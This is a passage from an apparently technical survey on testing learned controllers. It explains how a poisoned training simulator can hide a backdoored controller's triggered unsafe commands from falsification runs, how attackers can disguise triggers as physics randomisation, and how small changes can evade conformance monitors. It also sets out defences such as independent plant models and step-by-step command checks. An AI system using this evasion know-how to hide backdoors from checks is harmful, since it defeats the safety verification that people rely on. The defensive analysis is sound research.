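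Sasaki and colleagues also name attitude control as a benchmark on which the choice of model changed the outcome. But they list it as falsified by immrax in their results table and describe it as verified in their text, so only the pendulum is a clear reversal.

### Searching inside a poisoned simulator

The most convenient plant model is often the simulator used to train the controller. If an attacker has poisoned that simulator, it may hide the very behavior the search is meant to find. The simulator in the attack by Rathbun and colleagues, for example, cancels the attacker's chosen action in marked states. During a falsification run in that simulator, the controller could receive the trigger and issue the dangerous command, but the command would not affect the simulated plant, so the robustness value would stay positive.

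In the running example, a poisoned simulator might replace any command above 1 with −0.5x. The original bump at 0.8 would still produce a command of 2.6, but the simulated state would move to 0.4. Simulations would never find a violation, and a correct proof about the simulator's equations wouldn't show that the real system is safe. A surrogate trained on data from the same simulator would learn the same false response.

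When a controller issues an unsafe command, the physical system carries it out. Rathbun and colleagues trained controllers for two robots in poisoned simulators, then ran them on real hardware with depth cameras. When the trigger was in view, one controller made its robot accelerate into another robot at an intersection. The other controller made its robot, which was carrying a ball to a table, turn sharply, crash and drop the ball.

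For now, they advise using simulators whose code the user can inspect, though they warn that inspection can fail. Developers often randomly vary a simulator's physics and images so that a controller learns to cope with the real world, and an attacker can disguise the marks and the random actions as part of this variation.

An independent plant model is a stronger safeguard. The analyst can derive one from physical laws or obtain it from a different supplier, then repeat the search in it. Recording the controller's commands along with the plant's states also helps. In the running example, the command at 0.8 should raise the state by 2.6, but the poisoned simulator lowers it by 0.4. Checking every step against x' = x + u would expose the discrepancy as soon as one run hit the bump. This check can't help if the trigger appears in the simulator only during training, because the search then never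 tests the controller's response to it.

The independent model can be wrong too, so the analyst should test it against data from the real plant. Each recorded change of state should match the model's prediction to within its stated error. Data from normal operation are poorly suited to this test because they contain few of the commands that a trigger would cause. A better test drives the plant without the suspect controller, using commands from the actuator's whole range under conditions where a large command does no damage.

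Conformance tests have trouble detecting small or occasional changes. Wei and colleagues argue that limited data can't reveal a slight change in the plant's probabilities. Their own attack is easier to detect than this suggests if it runs constantly, because it raises the rate of slipping from 10% to 30% per side, or from 20% to 60% in total. A monitor that raises an alarm at 8 or more slips in 20 moves would catch this 98% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 3%. But the attacker can limit the change to a few moves. If the rate per side rose only from 10% to 11%, the monitor would need about 4,500 moves to keep the rates of missed attacks and false alarms at 5% each, although such a small change would also limit the damage the attacker could do.
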